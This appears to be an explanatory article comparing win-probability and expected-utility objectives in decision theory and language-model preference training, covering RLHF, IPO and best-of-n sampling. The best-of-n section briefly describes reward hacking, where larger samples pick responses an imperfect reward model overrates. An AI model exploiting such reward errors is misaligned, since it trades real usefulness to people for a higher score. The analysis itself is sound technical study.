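# When optimizing pairwise win probability diverges from maximizing expected human utility

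## The two objectives and when they agree

Expected utility and win probability are two ways to rank options with uncertain results. Expected utility is the average of how good the possible results are. Win probability is the chance that one option turns out better than another. Decision theorists have mostly worked with the average, while majority votes, sporting contests and several standard statistical tests count wins. The difference matters in practice for large language models because companies train them partly on people's judgments of which of two answers is better, and these judgments show which answer won but not by how much.

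Rankings by pairwise win probability and by expected utility are often the same. They differ when an option usually wins by a little but loses by a lot, and picking the usual winner can then leave people worse off on average.

### Utility, lotteries and wins

Utility is a number for how good an outcome is for a person. The differences between utilities must be meaningful, as well as their order. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) explain in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that if one improvement has a value of 5 and another a value of 1, the first must be worth exactly five of the second. Star ratings seldom meet this standard, since a five-star answer is not five times as good as a one-star answer in any definite sense. Utility's unit and zero point are arbitrary, as they are for temperature.

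A lottery is a set of possible outcomes, each with a probability. Its expected utility is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. A fair coin flip between utilities of 20 and 0 has an expected utility of 10. Preferring the lottery with the higher expected utility is the core of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's model of choice. In *Multivariate winning probabilities*, Montes, Montes and De Baets (2018) call this model the best-known way of ordering random quantities.

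The win probability of lottery X over lottery Y is the chance that an outcome drawn from X is higher than one drawn from Y, counting a tie as half a win: P(X > Y) + ½ P(X = Y). The win probabilities of X over Y and of Y over X add up to 1, so X wins more often than it loses when its win probability is above one half. The two draws may be independent, like separate dice, or linked, as when the same weather decides both. Linking the draws can change the win probability but not the expected utility of either lottery.

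### Three lotteries, two opposite rankings

Take three options.

| Option | Outcomes | Expected utility | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 for certain | 10 | 10 |
| B | 11 with probability 0.9, −90 with probability 0.1 | 0.9 | 11 |
| C | 9 with probability 0.9, 200 with probability 0.1 | 28.1 | 9 |

The expected utility of B is 0.9 × 11 − 0.1 × 90 = 9.9 − 9 = 0.9. For C it is 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 200 = 8.1 + 20 = 28.1. So C ranks first by expected utility, A second and B last, with wide gaps between them.

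Win probability reverses the first ranking, putting B first, A second and C last. B beats A whenever B yields 11, which is 90% of the time. A beats C whenever C yields 9, also 90% of the time. B beats C only when B yields 11 and C yields 9, which has probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 if the draws are independent.

Ghosh and Nanda (2021), in *Conditional Precedence Orders for Stochastic Comparison of Random Variables*, write the difference between two means as the chance of winning times the average margin of a win, minus the chance of losing times the average margin of a loss. For B against A, this is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 100 = −9.1. Win probability ignores the margins of 1 and 100, which is why the two objectives can disagree.

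Ghosh and Nanda give the example of a gambler who can take 999 points for certain or a 60% chance of 1,000 points. The gamble beats the sure option 60% of the time but averages only 600 points. They treat the sure 999 as the plainly sensible choice, and for most purposes it is, but they add that the gamble becomes the better choice in a match won by whoever has more points.

They also rescale the prizes so that 0 stays 0, 999 becomes 1 and 1,000 stays 1,000. The order of the outcomes is unchanged, so the risky scheme still wins 60% of the time. But its mean is now 600 against 1 for the alternative, so maximizing expected utility now means choosing the risky scheme. Del Barrio, Cuesta-Albertos and Matrán (2018), in *Some Indices to Measure Departures from Stochastic Order*, count it as an advantage that measures based on the chance of winning are unaffected by such rescaling. This is an advantage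 when the scale is arbitrary, but if the numbers are utilities, the rescaling changes how much better one outcome is than another, and the win probability does not reflect that change.

Leaving ties aside, a lottery beats a sure 10 more than half the time exactly when its median, or middle value, is above 10. B has a median of 11 and C has a median of 9, so B beats A more than half the time and C loses to A more than half the time. Changing B's −90 to −90 million, or C's 200 to 200 million, would leave every win probability in the example the same, because win probability depends only on which outcome is higher and not on the size of the difference.

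When both options are uncertain, the relevant median is the median of their difference, which may not equal the difference between their medians. Suppose X is 3 with probability 0.55 and 0 otherwise, while Y is 2 with probability 0.6 and 5 otherwise. X has the higher median, 3 against 2. But if the draws are independent, X wins only when X is 3 and Y is 2, which happens 33% of the time.

### Dominance and symmetry

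In some pairs of lotteries, one is clearly better. Lottery X has first-order stochastic dominance over lottery Y if, for every threshold, X is at least as likely as Y to exceed it. Del Barrio and colleagues illustrate this with heights. If two equally large groups each line up from shortest to tallest, one group dominates the other if each of its members is at least as tall as the person in the same position in the other line.

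Montes and colleagues cite the standard result that X dominates Y exactly when X has at least as high an expected value under every increasing utility function. Dominance is therefore unusually safe to act on, because people only need to agree on which outcomes are better, even if they disagree about how much each one is worth. *Dynamic Programming* (2024) concludes that an upward shift of this kind in a lottery makes all agents better off.

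If X dominates Y and the draws are independent, X wins at least half the time, counting ties as half a win. A short proof by del Barrio and colleagues replaces X with an independent copy of Y. Because X dominates Y, this replacement can't lower Y's chance of winning. Y wins exactly half the time against its own copy, so it wins at most half the time against X.

When two payoffs are not independent, one option can dominate another and still lose to it most of the time. Suppose a single roll of a fair ten-sided die decides both payoffs. Y pays the number rolled plus one half. X pays the number rolled plus one, except on a ten, when it pays 1. Y's possible payoffs are 1.5, 2.5 and so on up to 10.5, while X's are 1, 2 and so on up to 10, all equally likely, so Y dominates X. Yet X wins on nine rolls out of ten. Ghosh and Nanda construct a continuous version of the same reversal. Such dependence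 is common when a single person judges both options, because whatever affects that person's view of one may affect their view of the other.

Dominance is also rare. None of A, B and C dominates another. B is more likely than A to exceed 10 but less likely to exceed 0, and the other two pairs cross in the same way. *A new stochastic dominance criterion for dependent random variables with applications* (Belzunce and Martínez-Riquelme, 2026) gives a weaker condition that is enough for the two criteria to agree: for every margin t, X must beat Y by more than t at least as often as Y beats X by more than t. Setting t to zero shows that X wins at least as often as Y, and adding up over all positive margins shows that X's mean is at least as high. The condition allows for any dependence between the draws, and dominance with independent draws is a special case of it.

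The two objectives also agree for every pair whose difference in utility is symmetric about its mean, as when the difference is normally distributed. The mean and median of a symmetric distribution are equal, so if the mean difference is positive, the median difference is too. Suppose X is normal with mean 105 and standard deviation 20, and Y is normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 10. Neither dominates the other, because X's wider spread makes both very low and very high results more likely. But X has the higher mean and, for independent draws, wins about 59% of the time, according to figures from del Barrio and colleagues.

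When symmetric distributions have gaps, the one with the higher mean may not win more often. Let X be 10 or −10 with equal chances, and Y be 6 or −4 with equal chances. Y has the higher mean, 1 against 0, yet each wins half the time because the shift of 1 is too small to change the result of any draw. Del Barrio and colleagues prove that means and win probabilities give the same order for independent, symmetric lotteries, and they exclude this case by requiring some probability close to the centre of each.

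Skewed outcomes break the symmetry. B beats A 90% of the time and loses 10% of the time, but B never wins by as much as 50, while A wins by that much 10% of the time. When the advantage switches like this as the margin grows, the win probability and the mean can disagree. Belzunce and Martínez-Riquelme make the same criticism of any test that checks only whether the median difference is above zero, because it ignores how thick the two tails are.

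### From comparisons to a trained model

In the training of language models the lotteries are over responses to a prompt, and the evidence about utility comes from people who see two responses and mark the one they prefer. These marks are comparison data. To turn them into numbers, researchers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers response x to response y is

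P(x preferred to y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y)))).

Here u is utility, and β is the steepness with which choices respond to a difference in utility. With β = 1, a utility gap of zero gives each response an even chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance, a gap of 2 gives it 88%, and a gap of 5 gives it more than 99%. The model is a strong assumption. Zhang and Ranganath (2025) point out in *Preference learning made easy* that under this model, if people prefer one response to a second 60% of the time, and the second to a third 70% of the time, they must prefer the first to the third about 78% of the time.

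A reward model is a function that gives each response a single score. Developers fit it to the comparison data by adjusting the scores until the formula predicts the recorded choices as well as possible. A policy is the language model seen as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method, known as RLHF, into three steps: train a model that can follow users' questions, collect comparisons and fit a reward model to them, then adjust the policy so that its responses score highly. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process that also includes instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

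The last step normally includes a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving away from a reference policy, usually the model as it stood before this step. The penalty is based on Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average, over the new policy's responses, of the logarithm of the ratio of each response's new probability to its reference probability. Training then maximizes the expected reward minus λ times this divergence. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the idealized solution, in which each response's reference probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. That factor is proportional to e^(reward/λ), so a small λ lets the policy move far from the reference.

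With one evaluator, one Bradley-Terry utility and a free choice of policy, the two objectives have the same solution, as Zhang and Ranganath prove in their Proposition 4.1. A policy maximizes its win probability against any benchmark (the option or distribution of options it competes with) exactly when it gives only responses of the highest utility. This is because a response's chance of beating any given opponent rises with its utility u(x), so the response with the highest utility does best against every opponent and therefore also on average. The result extends to any objective that replaces the win probability in each comparison with a strictly increasing function of it. Expected reward is one of these, because the log-odds of winning are the difference in reward.

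Bradley-Terry choice is a case of the symmetry condition. It is equivalent to adding random noise to each utility before comparing, and the noise in the difference is symmetric about zero, so the response with higher utility wins more than half the time. The two objectives can diverge for mixtures of responses, whose utilities can be as skewed as those of B and C.

### Where the agreement ends

In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) give an example with three responses whose utilities are 0, log 9 and log 2, and preferences that fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly with β = 1. The second response beats the first 90% of the time and the third 82% of the time, so an unconstrained policy should always give the second, whether it is maximizing win probability or expected utility.

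If the policy must now give the first response exactly twice as often as the second, expected utility is highest when it gives the first two-thirds of the time and the second one-third of the time, for an average of (log 9)/3, or about 0.73. Always giving the third response yields only log 2, about 0.69, but beats the mixture with probability 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 2/11 = 50/99. This is a weaker version of C against A, since the mixture is usually worse than the steady option and occasionally much better. The margin is tiny, but the example shows that a correct Bradley-Terry model is not enough by itself to make the objectives agree.

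The KL penalty can act in a similar way, so the restriction is less artificial than it looks. Munos and colleagues sketch a two-stage choice in which a large penalty keeps the ratio between the first two responses close to two to one. Whitfill and Slocum note more generally that penalizing divergence is equivalent to limiting the policy to a neighbourhood of the original model. RLHF as developers run it therefore falls outside the conditions of Proposition 4.1. On any single prompt with one evaluator, both penalized objectives still raise the probability of better responses relative to worse ones, but by different amounts, because the reward includes the full utility gap while a win probability cannot exceed 1.

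That difference matters most when a developer has to trade improvements on one prompt against those on another. Whitfill and Slocum imagine two candidate models compared on three prompts. The first model corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, a utility gain of 100. The second has better spelling and style on the other two, a gain of 0.2 on each. If the evaluator always picks the better response, the second model wins two of the three comparisons, but the first provides 99.6 more total utility.

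Noise in the evaluator's choices can weaken this result. Under Bradley-Terry with β = 1, a response that is better by 0.2 wins only 55% of the time, and the first model has the higher average win probability, at 63%. The second model overtakes it once β passes about 5.5, where a 0.2 advantage wins three times out of four. In this example, a more reliable evaluator therefore makes the win count a worse guide to total utility.

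Whitfill and Slocum argue that the missing sizes can't be reliably inferred from how often people choose each response, because choice frequencies need not track importance. Fixing an obvious spelling mistake and replacing dangerous medical advice with safe advice can both produce frequencies near 100%, since nearly everyone will prefer the improved response. Preference datasets also tend to contain only one comparison per pair, so there is no frequency to measure.

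Trades between prompts seem to occur in practice. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 held-out examples through a run of direct preference optimization, a method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The average loss fell, but on 27% of the prompts it ended higher than at the start. A higher loss is only indirect evidence of a worse response, but it suggests that training traded worse performance on some prompts for better performance on others, without information about which gains mattered more.

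The proof of Proposition 4.1 depends on a single utility, so it doesn't apply when people disagree. If a change raises utility by 1 for 51 people and lowers it by 10 for the other 49, it wins a majority of comparisons with the status quo but lowers average utility by 4.39.

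## Winning against a fixed benchmark and the attitude to risk it implies

Often the opponent stays the same whichever option a person picks, as when a fund manager tries to beat a market index or a developer tests each candidate model against the previous version. Maximizing the chance of beating a fixed benchmark is a form of expected-utility maximization. But the benchmark determines the utility function, which may be quite different from the utility of the people affected.

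### Win probability as an expected utility

Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1996), in *Expected Utility Without Utility*, derive the result in two steps. Let X be the outcome of an option and V the outcome of the benchmark, and suppose the two are independent. Let U(x) be the probability that V is no higher than x, which statisticians call the cumulative distribution function of V. If X turns out to be x, it does at least as well as V with probability U(x). Averaging over the possible values of X gives

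P(X ≥ V) = E[U(X)].

The right-hand side is the expected utility of X for someone whose utility function is U. This formula counts a tie as a win. If a tie counts as half a win, U(x) becomes P(V < x) + ½ P(V = x), and the rest of the argument is unchanged.

The earlier lotteries A (10 for certain), B (11, with a 10% risk of −90) and C (9, with a 10% chance of 200) show how much win probabilities depend on the benchmark. The table gives their win probabilities against two benchmarks, each uniformly distributed over its range.

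| Benchmark's range | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 11 | 50% | 90% | 10% |
| −100 to 200 | 36.7% | 33.6% | 42.7% |

Against the narrow benchmark, an outcome of 11 always wins and an outcome of 9 always loses, so gains above 11 and losses below 9 make no difference, and B ranks first. Against the wide benchmark, every extra unit of utility adds 1/300 to the chance of winning, whether it takes the outcome from −90 to −89 or from 199 to 200. The ranking therefore matches the one by expected utility, with C first and B last.

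Only a uniform benchmark guarantees this agreement. Two utility functions rank all lotteries alike only if they differ at most in their unit and zero point. So if outcomes are measured in units of a person's utility, U must be a straight line over the range of possible outcomes, which means that V must be spread uniformly over that range. V may also have some probability of falling outside the range, because this changes every option's win probability in the same way without changing their order.

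When outcomes are amounts of money, the utilities of the benchmark's amounts must be uniformly distributed. For example, if a person's utility is the square root of an amount between 0 and 100, the matching benchmark falls below 25 half the time, because the utility of 25 is 5, halfway between 0 and 10.

The derivation also works in reverse. Any continuous, increasing and bounded utility function can be rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and read as the cumulative distribution of some benchmark. The difference in rescaled utility between two outcomes is the probability that the benchmark falls between them. Bordley and LiCalzi (2000), in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, extend the equivalence to Savage's theory of choice, in which people act on their own probabilities. They prove that nobody can tell from such a person's choices whether the person is maximizing expected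 utility or the probability of meeting an uncertain target.

The usual way of measuring utility already produces a probability. An analyst asks a person to consider a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst outcome otherwise, and to choose the p that makes the gamble as good as having x for certain. That p is the utility of x.

Someone who maximizes wins against a fixed, independent benchmark is therefore as consistent as any other expected-utility maximizer, but the benchmark may not supply the right utility function.

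### Readings of the benchmark, and two limits

Castagnoli and Li Calzi offer three interpretations of V but admit that none seems completely convincing. V could be what a person expects to get by walking away from the decision, as when a gambler leaves the casino and buys shares instead. It could be a minimum acceptable result, known only roughly, such as the wealth needed to avoid ruin. Or it could be what someone in that person's position can fairly expect from the gambles open to them.

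The first limit on the equivalence is that U must be bounded, because a probability cannot exceed 1. A utility function that rises in a straight line forever therefore cannot be the win probability against any benchmark. Castagnoli and Li Calzi respond that any realistic set of prizes has a best and a worst member, and that the function can be rescaled within those limits. This works if the limits are known in advance. Against the benchmark running from −100 to 200, an unforeseen outcome of 10,000 would count for no more than an outcome of 200.

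The second limit is that the benchmark must be independent of the outcome compared with it. Castagnoli and LiCalzi (2006), in *Benchmarking real-valued acts*, describe an investor who wants to maximize the chance of having enough money at retirement. The amount she will need depends on her health and her family, while her returns depend on the economy. If some of the same events affect both, the chance that a given return will be enough depends on which of those events occur. Bordley and LiCalzi give inflation as an example, since the same nominal return is more likely to meet a target when prices are stable.

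When the benchmark and the options are linked like this, win probability still gives a consistent ranking, but its utility function can vary with the state of the world. Castagnoli and LiCalzi assume finitely many states, at least three of which matter, and preferences that are complete, transitive, continuous and always favour more over less. They show that such preferences have a benchmark representation exactly when they satisfy Savage's sure-thing principle, under which the ranking of two options does not depend on the states where both give the same outcome. Ordinary expected utility, with one utility function for all states, requires a stronger condition and corresponds to an independent benchmark.

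Dependence between the options and the benchmark can also make a win maximizer choose a dominated option. In the earlier example with the ten-sided die, if Y is the benchmark, the dominated option X scores 90% and Y itself scores 50%. An independent benchmark never has this effect, because E[U(X)] cannot fall when X is replaced by an option that stochastically dominates it.

### Rising and falling density

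A win maximizer's attitude to risk depends on the benchmark's density, which is the slope of U. Bordley and LiCalzi point out that this density acts as marginal utility, the value of a little more. Where the density falls as outcomes improve, each further gain adds less to the probability of winning than the one before, so the maximizer is risk-averse. Where the density rises, the maximizer is risk-seeking. Above the benchmark's highest possible outcome, the density is zero and a win is certain, so the margin no longer matters.

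When a benchmark's utility is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a sure utility of −1 beats it 16% of the time, and a coin flip between −1.5 and −0.5 beats it 19% of the time. The effect reverses at +1, where the sure outcome wins 84% of the time and a coin flip between 0.5 and 1.5 wins 81%. An expected-utility maximizer would be indifferent in both cases, because the sure outcome and the coin flip have the same average utility.

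Castagnoli and Li Calzi use the density to explain ordinary risk aversion. A person whose utility for money rises more slowly as the amount grows behaves like someone competing with a benchmark that is usually low. They suggest that people who think in terms of gains and losses may have a benchmark clustered around their current wealth. This would make them avoid risk with gains and seek it with losses, the pattern that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described in prospect theory. They offer no experiment to test this possible explanation.

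When the option is also normal, there is an exact formula. Let X have mean μ and standard deviation s, and let V have mean m and standard deviation t. If they are independent, X − V is normal with mean μ − m and variance s² + t², so

P(X > V) = Φ((μ − m) / √(s² + t²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Raising s moves the fraction towards zero and the win probability towards one half. This helps when μ is below m and hurts when μ is above m. The table compares a steady and a volatile option in each position, with V standard normal.

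| Position | Option | Mean | Standard deviation | Win probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind | Steady | −0.5 | 0.1 | 31% |
| Behind | Volatile | −0.8 | 2 | 36% |
| Ahead | Steady | 1 | 0.1 | 84% |
| Ahead | Volatile | 1.5 | 2 | 75% |

In both positions the option with the lower average utility wins more often, and the sacrifice can be large. A win maximizer who is behind would accept a mean as low as about −1.11 to get the larger spread. One who is ahead would refuse the larger spread unless the mean rose from 1 to about 2.2.

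A more uncertain benchmark weakens both effects because its distribution is closer to uniform over any given range. In the table's examples, the option with the higher mean has the better chance of winning in both positions once t exceeds about 1.8. Bordley and LiCalzi apply the same reasoning to choices about the distant future. If a person's target drifts at random over the years, its variance grows, so today's best estimate of their future preferences should be less risk-averse above the current position and less risk-seeking below it.

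Combining benchmarks also changes the attitude to risk. Bordley and LiCalzi consider a group that wants a result to satisfy every member. If the members' targets are independent, the group's U is the product of the individual ones. With two members whose targets are uniform between 0 and 1, each U is x and the product is x², so two risk-neutral people form a risk-seeking group. If satisfying either member is enough, the group's U is 1 − (1 − x)² and the group is risk-averse. The x² calculation also applies to a contestant who must beat two rivals at once, although real rivals may change their strategies in response.

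### Training against a reference model

In language-model training, the fixed benchmark is usually the reference policy. Suppose first that a judge always picks the response with the higher reward. The probability that a response beats a random response from the reference policy is then U at that response's reward. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024) call this probability the calibrated reward in *InfAlign*. A policy's win rate is the average calibrated reward of its responses, which is Castagnoli and Li Calzi's formula in another setting. A developer can therefore maximize win rate with ordinary RLHF software by replacing each reward with its calibrated version, without changing the KL penalty.

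A judge who follows the Bradley-Terry model makes noisier choices, but the win-probability curve still flattens. With β = 1 and a single reference response of utility 0, raising a response's utility from 0 to 1 adds 23 percentage points to its chance of winning, while raising it from 5 to 10 adds less than one. A policy whose responses always have utility 2 wins 88% of the time, while one that alternates between 0.5 and 5 wins 81% despite its higher average of 2.75. When utilities are below the reference's, the variable policy wins more often. A policy whose responses always have utility −2 wins 12% of the time, while one that alternates between −5 and −0.5 wins 19% despite its lower average of −2.75.

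This attitude to risk matters when a KL penalty or limited training keeps the policy from always giving the best response.

Transforming the probabilities can remove this attitude to risk or replace it with another. Zhang and Ranganath define a family of objectives for this purpose, called h-win rates. An h-win rate is the average of h(p) over prompts and pairs of responses, where p is the probability that the policy's response is preferred to the benchmark's and h is a strictly increasing function. With h(p) = p, this is the ordinary win rate. The main alternatives are the logarithm, log p, and the logit, or log odds, log(p/(1 − p)).

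| Function h | Implied utility against one reference response, under Bradley-Terry | Attitude to risk |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | S-shaped | Seeking when behind, averse when ahead |
| Logarithm | Steep when far behind, flat when far ahead | Averse everywhere |
| Logit | Straight line | Neutral |

The last row holds because, under Bradley-Terry, the logit of the probability that x is preferred to y is β(u(x) − u(y)). Averaging over the benchmark's responses gives β times the difference between u(x) and the benchmark's average utility. The benchmark's average is constant, so maximizing the logit-win rate also maximizes average utility, and the choice of benchmark no longer matters.

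The transformation has to come before the averaging. In the example above, averaging the logits gives 2.75 for the alternating policy and 2 for the steady one, which ranks them correctly. Taking the logit of the overall win rates gives 1.44 and 2, which is still the wrong order because the logit is an increasing function and so preserves the ranking by win rate. A leaderboard that converts overall win rates to a logarithmic scale therefore keeps the attitude to risk that the win rates implied.

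In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) had earlier combined such a transformation with a KL penalty. Their objective, ΨPO, maximizes the average of Ψ(p) minus λ times the divergence from the reference policy, where Ψ is any non-decreasing function. They prove that when Ψ is the logit and preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model, ΨPO has the same solution as RLHF and direct preference optimization.

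Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues regard the logit as a source of trouble. It rises about as much when a preference goes from 99% to 99.6% as when it goes from 50% to 73%, and it is infinite at 100%. If one response always beats another, the optimal policy never produces the losing response, however strong the KL penalty. With little data, a preference can look like 100% by chance. A response that people prefer 80% of the time will win its first three comparisons 51% of the time, which makes the estimated preference 100%. They think RLHF suffers less from this problem than direct preference optimization, because in practice developers do not fit the reward model closely enough for its scores to become extreme.

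The proposed remedy, identity preference optimization (IPO), sets Ψ(p) = p and so maximizes the ordinary win rate minus the KL penalty. The solution multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor proportional to e^(win rate/λ). Since a win rate lies between 0 and 1, the odds between two responses can change by a factor of at most e^(1/λ), or about 2.7 when λ is 1. Under RLHF with the same λ, a reward gap of 5 changes the odds by a factor of about 148.

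Whether that cap is an improvement depends on what the near-certain preferences reflect. If the Bradley-Terry utilities measure how much better one response is than another, a gap of 5 should get five times the weight of a gap of 1, and IPO discards that information to gain stability. If near-certain preferences only reflect differences that are easy to see, like the spelling mistake in the earlier example, the logit exaggerates their importance and the cap reduces that exaggeration.

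So far, the choice of function seems to matter less in training than in theory. Zhang and Ranganath trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on two preference datasets, using the identity, the logarithm and the logit with four strengths of KL penalty and three ways of estimating preferences. No function did best in every setting. The reduction in loss during training predicted the final win rate better than the choice of function did. But they scored the models only by win rate, so the experiment can't show whether the logit produced more average utility.

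### Best-of-n sampling

A developer can also raise the win rate without any training by using best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the reference policy, scores each with a reward model and returns the highest-scoring one. Only the order of the scores matters, so multiplying them all by ten or widening the gaps between the highest scores doesn't change which response is returned.

If no two responses tie and the judge uses the same rewards that selected the response, best-of-n beats the reference policy with probability n/(n + 1). The calibrated reward of a random reference response is uniform between 0 and 1, because a response is equally likely to hold any rank, and the highest of n independent uniform numbers averages n/(n + 1). Best-of-4 therefore wins 80% of the time and best-of-99 wins 99% of the time.

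In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove that n/(n + 1) is an upper limit on the win rate when a model has finitely many possible responses. They also show that log n − (n − 1)/n, which researchers had widely used as the exact divergence of the policy from the reference, is only an upper limit. With two equally likely responses, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, while the formula grows without bound as n increases. Both limits are close to exact when the model seldom produces the same response twice.

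Best-of-n achieves nearly the highest win rate possible for a given divergence from the reference model. It multiplies the reference probability of each response by n times the (n − 1)th power of its calibrated reward. This is the RLHF solution when the reward is the logarithm of the calibrated reward and λ is 1/(n − 1). Gui, Garbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, describe best-of-n as essentially RLHF with a transformed reward. The exact optimum for win rate uses the calibrated reward itself instead of its logarithm. At a divergence of 0.64, the same as that of best-of-4, the optimum wins 80.4% of the time and best-of-4 wins 80%.

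Best-of-n sampling can be far from the best way to raise average utility. Suppose that 99% of the reference policy's responses have utilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the other 1% have a utility of about 100. Best-of-4 finds one of these exceptional responses 3.9% of the time, for an average utility of about 4.7. A policy with the same divergence from the reference policy could instead raise only the probability of the exceptional responses, and give them 26% of the time. Its average utility would be about 26.5, but it would win only 63% of its comparisons with the reference policy.

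Best-of-4 sampling returns a response from the worst 1% only when all four draws come from there, which happens once in 100 million tries. Selecting responses that win comparisons therefore also avoids the worst ones, at least while the reward model gives bad responses low scores.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) plots an example in which ordinary best-of-n stays well short of the best trade-off between average reward and divergence until n reaches about 50. The paper proposes choosing among the n draws at random, with odds that grow exponentially with the reward, so that the choice depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. As n grows, the resulting distribution approaches the ideal RLHF solution, and the divergence between the two shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

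All of this assumes that the reward model is correct. In practice, a larger n makes best-of-n more likely to pick a response that the model overrates, which is known as reward hacking. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* shows that when the reward model is imperfect, taking more samples can lower the expected true reward of best-of-n. In theory, a more complicated version that penalizes unlikely responses does better in that setting.

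Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a different conclusion by changing the objective to win rate. They measure the reward model's error by how often it misorders two typical responses. By these standards, best-of-n is optimal if n is well chosen, and the more complicated version can be arbitrarily worse. Too large an n still leads to reward hacking, so they add a different penalty that prevents it.

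The two analyses are consistent, because a reward model can order nearly all pairs correctly and still lose most of the available utility. In the example with exceptional responses, a reward model that ranks those responses last and makes no other mistake misorders only about 2% of pairs. Best-of-4 still wins about 79% of the time, but average utility falls from 4.7 to 0.8. Sriraman and Block prove more generally that a low rate of misordering does not guarantee a small loss of expected reward. They doubt that this loss means much when people supply only comparisons, since there may then be no true numerical reward.

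The distinction disappears for tasks where answers are either right or wrong. A policy's win rate over the reference is then one half plus half the difference in their accuracy, so maximizing win rate is the same as maximizing accuracy.

### Choosing a transformation on purpose

Best-of-n takes a lot of compute because each answer requires n responses. *BOND* therefore trains a policy to imitate the best-of-n distribution directly, which builds the same preference for winning into the model. More recent methods let developers choose how to transform the reward.

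For each prompt, Balashankar and colleagues sample responses from the reference policy (100 in their experiments) and record the share that a new response beats. They then transform this share, the calibrated reward, to suit how people will use the model. If the system will return the best of several samples, an occasional excellent response is worth more than steady quality, so they use a function that grows exponentially with the reward. For safety, they imagine an attacker who samples repeatedly and keeps the worst response, so they use a function that is steepest at low rewards.

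With four samples per prompt, the first approach raised the win rate by up to 3% on a helpfulness dataset and 8% on a summarization dataset, compared with the best existing method. The second raised it by up to 5% on a harmlessness dataset. A larger language model picked the winners, and its choices matched human choices about 77% of the time.

*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) uses the same calibration to simplify computation. The RLHF solution contains a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one, and calculating it normally means summing over every possible response. Once calibration has made the reference rewards uniform, the constant is λ(e^(1/λ) − 1), and training can fit the policy to individual scores without pairs.

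Calibration also puts every prompt on the same scale. This is useful if reward scores from different prompts are not comparable, and Balashankar and colleagues found that the relation between scores and ranks varied across a sample of ten prompts. They treat this variation as an error to correct, but if some of it reflects how much is at stake, calibration removes that information too. Moving from the median response to the 90th percentile adds 0.4 to the calibrated reward whether the improvement corrects a dangerous medical error or a spelling mistake. In Castagnoli and LiCalzi's terms, each prompt is a state with its own utility function, and the reference model's range of responses to that prompt determines how much a given improvement counts.

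## Preferring whichever gamble is more likely to win, and why it can go in circles

When every option is compared with the same benchmark, each has a single probability of winning, so a person can always rank them. When options compete directly, each option's benchmark is its rival, so the benchmark changes from one comparison to the next. Someone who wants to win will then choose whichever of two lotteries is more likely to give the better outcome, which decision theorists call a preference for the most probable winner. The rule applies to every pair, but the resulting preferences can form a circle, so that a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

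### Three dice

The simplest example uses three unusual dice, A, B and C, unrelated to the earlier lotteries of the same names. Each number on a die appears on two of its faces.

| Die | Numbers | Mean | Beats | Win probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 9 | 5 | B | 5/9 |
| B | 1, 6, 8 | 5 | C | 5/9 |
| C | 3, 5, 7 | 5 | A | 5/9 |

Any two of the dice can land in nine equally likely combinations. A beats B in five of them, because its 9 beats all three of B's numbers and its 2 and 4 each beat the 1. B beats C in five, because its 8 beats all three of C's numbers and its 6 beats the 3 and the 5. C beats A in five, because its 7 and 5 each beat the 2 and the 4, and its 3 beats the 2.

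Expected utility can't produce such a circle. The average margins of A over B, B over C, and C over A always add up to zero, so they can't all be positive. The three corresponding win probabilities, however, can all exceed one half.

The circle disappears when the opponent is fixed. Die C has the best chance of winning against A, and B has the worst. The best choice is A against B, and B against C. Each opponent gives a consistent ranking of the dice, but the three rankings differ, and the most-probable-winner rule takes one comparison from each.

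*Predictably intransitive preferences* (Butler and Pogrebna, 2018) traces the paradox to Hugo Steinhaus and Stanisław Trybuła, who described it in 1959 and applied it to the strength of steel bars. A random bar from batch A may usually be stronger than one from batch B, one from B usually stronger than one from batch C, and one from C usually stronger than one from A. In 1972, Colin Blyth discussed the problem for choices between random alternatives. Butler and Pogrebna count him among those who didn't think such circles made the preference unreasonable.

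Three portfolios show how high the win probabilities in such a circle can be. The safe one earns $3 million for certain. The medium one earns $4 million with probability 2/3 and $1 million otherwise. The long shot earns $5 million with probability 1/3 and $2 million otherwise. All three average $3 million. The medium portfolio beats the safe one two-thirds of the time, the safe one beats the long shot two-thirds of the time, and the long shot beats the medium one 5/9 of the time.

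Replacing 2/3 with p throughout gives win probabilities of p, p and 1 − p². All three are equal when p = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 61.8%. Steinhaus and Trybuła showed that in any circle of three independent lotteries, at least one win probability must be no higher than this value.

### Independent draws and shared states

The dice roll separately, but in many comparisons the same event affects both options. Suppose lottery Y pays 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 in six equally likely states of the world, and lottery X pays 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 1 in the same states. Each lottery pays every number from 1 to 6 with the same probability, so the two distributions are identical. Yet X wins in five of the six states. If the draws were independent, each lottery would win 15 of the 36 possible combinations, and the other six would be ties.

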